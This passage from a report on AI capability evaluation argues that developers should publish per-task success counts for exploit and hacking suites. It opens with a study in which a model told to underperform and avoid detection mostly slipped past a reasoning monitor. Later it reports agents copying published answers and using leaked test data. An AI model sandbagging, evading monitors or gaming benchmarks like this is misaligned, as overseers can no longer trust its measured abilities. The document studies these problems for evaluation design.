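Deliberate failure would be harder to see. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. The researchers could identify those questions only because they had results for each one, with and without the instruction. The experiment shows only that Astra can hold back when told to, but the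 upper limits in the table rest on the assumption that it was trying.

### What counts as one task

Per-task results can mislead if several tasks have the same solution. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on the Firefox suite in April 2026, its staff examined the successful runs and found that almost all of them used the same two bugs, whichever category of crash they had started from. A table of the 50 categories could have shown dozens of separate successes even though the model had only two good exploits.

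Anthropic then removed those two bugs and repeated the evaluation. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models and used four distinct bugs across the two versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's staff suspected that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as the best candidates but failed to exploit them. They suspected that once the two were removed, it turned to bugs it could handle. If so, the original average understated what the model could do, and a list of results by category would not have shown why.

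Readers could make the opposite mistake with Opus 4.8's 22 exploits. If all 22 used one bug, from 22 different starting points, a table by category would show no reliable success anywhere. But an attacker who wants a Firefox exploit doesn't care which crash the model started from, and at 8.8% per attempt, 50 attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one working exploit. For this suite, a table of the bugs the model exploited, with the number of runs that tried each, would be more useful than a table of categories.

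Suites differ in whether they accept an unintended solution. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been assigned, recalled a different one from a later year, and used that to run its own code. OpenAI cites this as a sign that memorised vulnerabilities may inflate the score. ExploitGym, a suite of 869 known flaws, counts a success only if an AI judge confirms that the exploit used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the judge is the same model as the one being tested. A per-task table should include the suite's rule on unintended solutions, because an exploit of the wrong flaw can be treated as either a false success or a real ability.

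Partial credit causes a more basic confusion between average score and success rate. *Section 3*, a web transcription of the Mythos Preview card, gives Sonnet 4.6 4.4% on the original Firefox suite. A reader could take this for 11 working exploits in 250 attempts. Anthropic's later card, which publishes the count for each grade, shows that Sonnet 4.6 produced no working exploits. It reached the halfway grade, worth 0.5, in 22 attempts, which also averages to 4.4%.

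### Reports that publish more

Some evaluators already publish results for each task. METR does so on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page last updated in May 2026. It runs each model six times on every task in a suite of software, machine-learning and security tasks. The headline figure for each model is its time horizon. METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. The page also has a chart that plots every task as a point coloured by the model's success rate, and anyone can download the raw data.

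The page also explains why the average needs this supplement. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every such task, all six attempts at a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. A reader who knew only the time horizon could easily have assumed that GPT-5 had an even chance on each two-hour task.

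METR's success rates involve some human judgement. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts in which the model may have cheated, and several people review these attempts and change scores where needed. METR also warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which limits what readers can learn from the page about the strongest models.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, went further and released the complete logs of 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine suites. Each task has its own identifier, so outsiders can calculate success rates by task. They can also check the logs for problems that a table of counts would not reveal. Some agents, for example, had searched the web for a suite's published answers instead of doing the work. In one suite, an instruction not to guess led some models to withhold answers even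 after they had found the right information, so they scored zero on tasks they could have answered correctly. One agent for airline customer service had access to leaked test data, so the researchers threw out its results.

The leaderboard covers coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Kapoor and colleagues postponed adding a cybersecurity suite because it was difficult to integrate, so the most open release in the sample leaves out cybersecurity, the domain where hidden abilities matter most.

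They found earlier tests of four or more of the models with the same agent software for only two of their nine suites. That count concerns comparisons between models, and none of these documents measures how often averages hide reliably solved tasks. Measuring that would require drawing a random sample of capability reports and applying the test to every low result. Because the test shows only that a result could hide a reliably solved task, the evaluators would then have to be asked for their per-task counts to find out whether it does.

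Less complete disclosures can still show whether a model solves a task reliably. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public hacking suite, on all ten attempts at each. The Mythos 5.1 card states in a figure caption that the model succeeded on the DNA screening test exactly once. Without that caption, "1 of 10 pathogens" could also have meant that the model succeeded with one pathogen every time.

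### What each format shows

An evaluator who doesn't want to publish a full table has several alternatives. In the running example, with ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, they would look like this:

| Published figures | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 17 | 2 | 11 |
| Tasks solved always, sometimes, never | 0, 17, 33 | 2, 0, 48 | 1, 10, 39 |
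| pass@10 and pass^10 | 34% and 0% | 4% and 4% | 22% and 2% |
| pass@2 and pass^2 | 7.9% and 0.1% | 4% and 4% | 6% and 2% |
| Highest success rate on any task | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Successes per task, sorted | 2, 2, 2, then fourteen 1s | 10, 10 | 10, then ten 1s |

(These are estimates from the observed counts. Pattern C's pass@10 was 15% earlier because that calculation treated the ten tasks with one success as having a true probability of 0.1.)

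The number of tasks solved at least once is misleading on its own. It makes pattern B look like the weakest system, with two tasks against 17 in pattern A. Combined with the mean, it shows that pattern B solves both tasks reliably, because 20 successes on two tasks must be two perfect records. The two figures still don't reveal the reliably solved task in pattern C, where the same 20 successes are spread over 11 tasks, an average rate of 18%.

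A report can separate all three patterns in one line by counting the tasks solved always, sometimes and never. When k equals the number of attempts, pass@k and pass^k give the same information, but the counts are easier to understand. With ten attempts, pass^10 is the share of tasks always solved, and pass@10 is the share solved at least once. The "sometimes" group, however, includes both tasks solved once in ten attempts and tasks solved nine times. A task with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has only a 35% chance of being solved all ten times, so it would usually land in this group. Counting tasks with at least nine successes would include it 74% of the time.

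Publishing pass@2 and pass^2 together gives a reader only one number beyond the mean, because pass@2 is always twice the mean minus pass^2. That number is enough to identify pattern B, where the repeat success rate is 1. In pattern C the repeat success rate is 0.5, and a reader can't tell from that whether any task is reliably solved.

Reporting pass@k for a larger k, without pass^k, can also leave open how many tasks a model solves reliably. OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4 for SRE-Bench, which asks a model to work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing their source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article that lists values from the card's charts, Sol solved 55.9% on the first try and 68.7% within four tries. Those scores are consistent with Sol solving about 180 programs with probability 0.81 each and never solving the rest, in which case it solves none reliably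 by the 0.9 standard. They are also consistent with Sol solving 155 programs with probability 0.9 each and the other 107 with probability of about 0.065 each. Astra's scores are much higher, at 88.0% and 99.2%, but they are still consistent with it solving 260 programs with probability 0.887 each, and so none reliably.

The least an evaluator can publish to show directly whether any task is reliably solved is the highest success rate on a single task. Anthropic reported a similar maximum in the Mythos 5.2 card, for a human study in which teams of scientists worked with the model on difficult research problems. No team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A maximum of 3 rules out even one excellent report, which an average of 3 would not. When a suite has few attempts per task, though, the highest observed rate is partly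 luck, so the evaluator also has to publish the number of attempts and tasks. The maximum also doesn't show how many tasks reached it.

Sorted success counts, or a plot of them, show the full spread of results across tasks and omit only the tasks' identities. A reader can use them to calculate the mean, every version of pass@k and pass^k, and the intraclass correlation. The reader can't check whether the two tasks with the most successes are the trivial ones, or whether they belong to the same attack.

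A per-task table lets a reader follow a task from one model to the next. Mythos 5 reached the top OSS-Fuzz grade in 13 trials and Mythos 5.1 on 17 targets. If each model had one attempt per target and a 2% chance of success on every target, both would succeed on the same target 0.3 times on average. An overlap of ten or more targets would be strong evidence that this family of models can consistently exploit those targets. Anthropic could publish the overlap without running the evaluation again.

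### Objections to disclosure

Publishing which tasks a model solves could help attackers decide what to use it for. The concern is strongest when a task corresponds to a real weakness. All but one of the flaws in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench are zero-days, which the software's makers didn't know about, and OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected software until the makers can fix it.

But OpenAI still published counts by category. Astra defeated four of five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of fourteen file parsers and one of three network proxies, while Sol defeated one runtime and nothing else. An evaluator could similarly publish success counts under coded names, such as "parser 7: five of five", and keep the key private. Coded names protect less when the suite is public, because someone could run another model on the same tasks and match the codes by comparing results.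 Sorted counts without names are safer then. Attackers can learn even from a coded table that persistence will work against some target, but they can already learn this from system cards, which describe the model's most impressive exploits.

Some evaluators worry that publishing detailed results will leak the test, so that later models train on it. But success counts contain neither the questions nor the answers. METR publishes every task's success rate while keeping some of its tasks private and requiring companies that run models on them to retain no data. Complete logs are riskier because they can include working solutions. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents looking up answers online, and models could exploit published logs in the same way.

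The cost of repeated attempts varies enormously. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each, and at that price the running example's 500 attempts would cost $920. A far more expensive case is OpenAI's test of Astra, which could use up to 64 subagents to look for unknown flaws in a hardened browser. Astra took 29 hours to produce a first working exploit and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. Repeating that ten times just to estimate a success rate would be hard to justify, especially since a single success already shows that the model can do it.

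For most suites, rerunning only the solved tasks would keep computing costs down. Ten more attempts at each of the 17 solved OSS-Fuzz targets would add 170 attempts, about a fifth of a full pass over the suite. People's time may cost more than computing. METR estimates that its roughly 1,000 attempts per model should in theory take about a day, but restarts, repairs and checks for cheating extend the process to at least one to two weeks.

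Withholding per-task counts doesn't make the evidence less noisy, because the mean is calculated from the same counts. Small counts are still noisy, and readers may take a table of them too literally. The problem is worst with single attempts, where every task shows either 0% or 100% and any suite looks bimodal. Even five successes in five attempts establish only that p is above 0.55. But a perfect record can be informative when the mean is low. If Opus 4.8 had the same 8.8% chance of success in every Firefox category, the chance of five successes out of five in at least one of the 50 categories would be about one in 4,000.

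More attempts reduce the noise only if the system stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, and that one service could supply versions with different numerical precision under the same name. An evaluator who spreads attempts over several months should therefore publish the dates as well as the counts.

If even coded results are too sensitive to publish, developers can give them to outside reviewers in a confidential annex. They already share other sensitive material this way. OpenAI keeps details in an internal report when they could help attackers, and has shown its biological threat scenarios to selected outside experts. Anthropic gave external reviewers details about its research progress that it left out of the Mythos Preview card. A table of successes and attempts for every task would be a small addition.

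An annex helps the public only if the reviewers can report what they found. In METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, the reviewers could say that withheld examples had affected their conclusions, but only because Anthropic didn't use its veto. A developer could agree in advance that reviewers will publish three numbers about the per-task results, whatever they are: how many tasks the model solved on every attempt, how many attempts it made at each, and how many of the successes the reviewers consider relevant to the harm.
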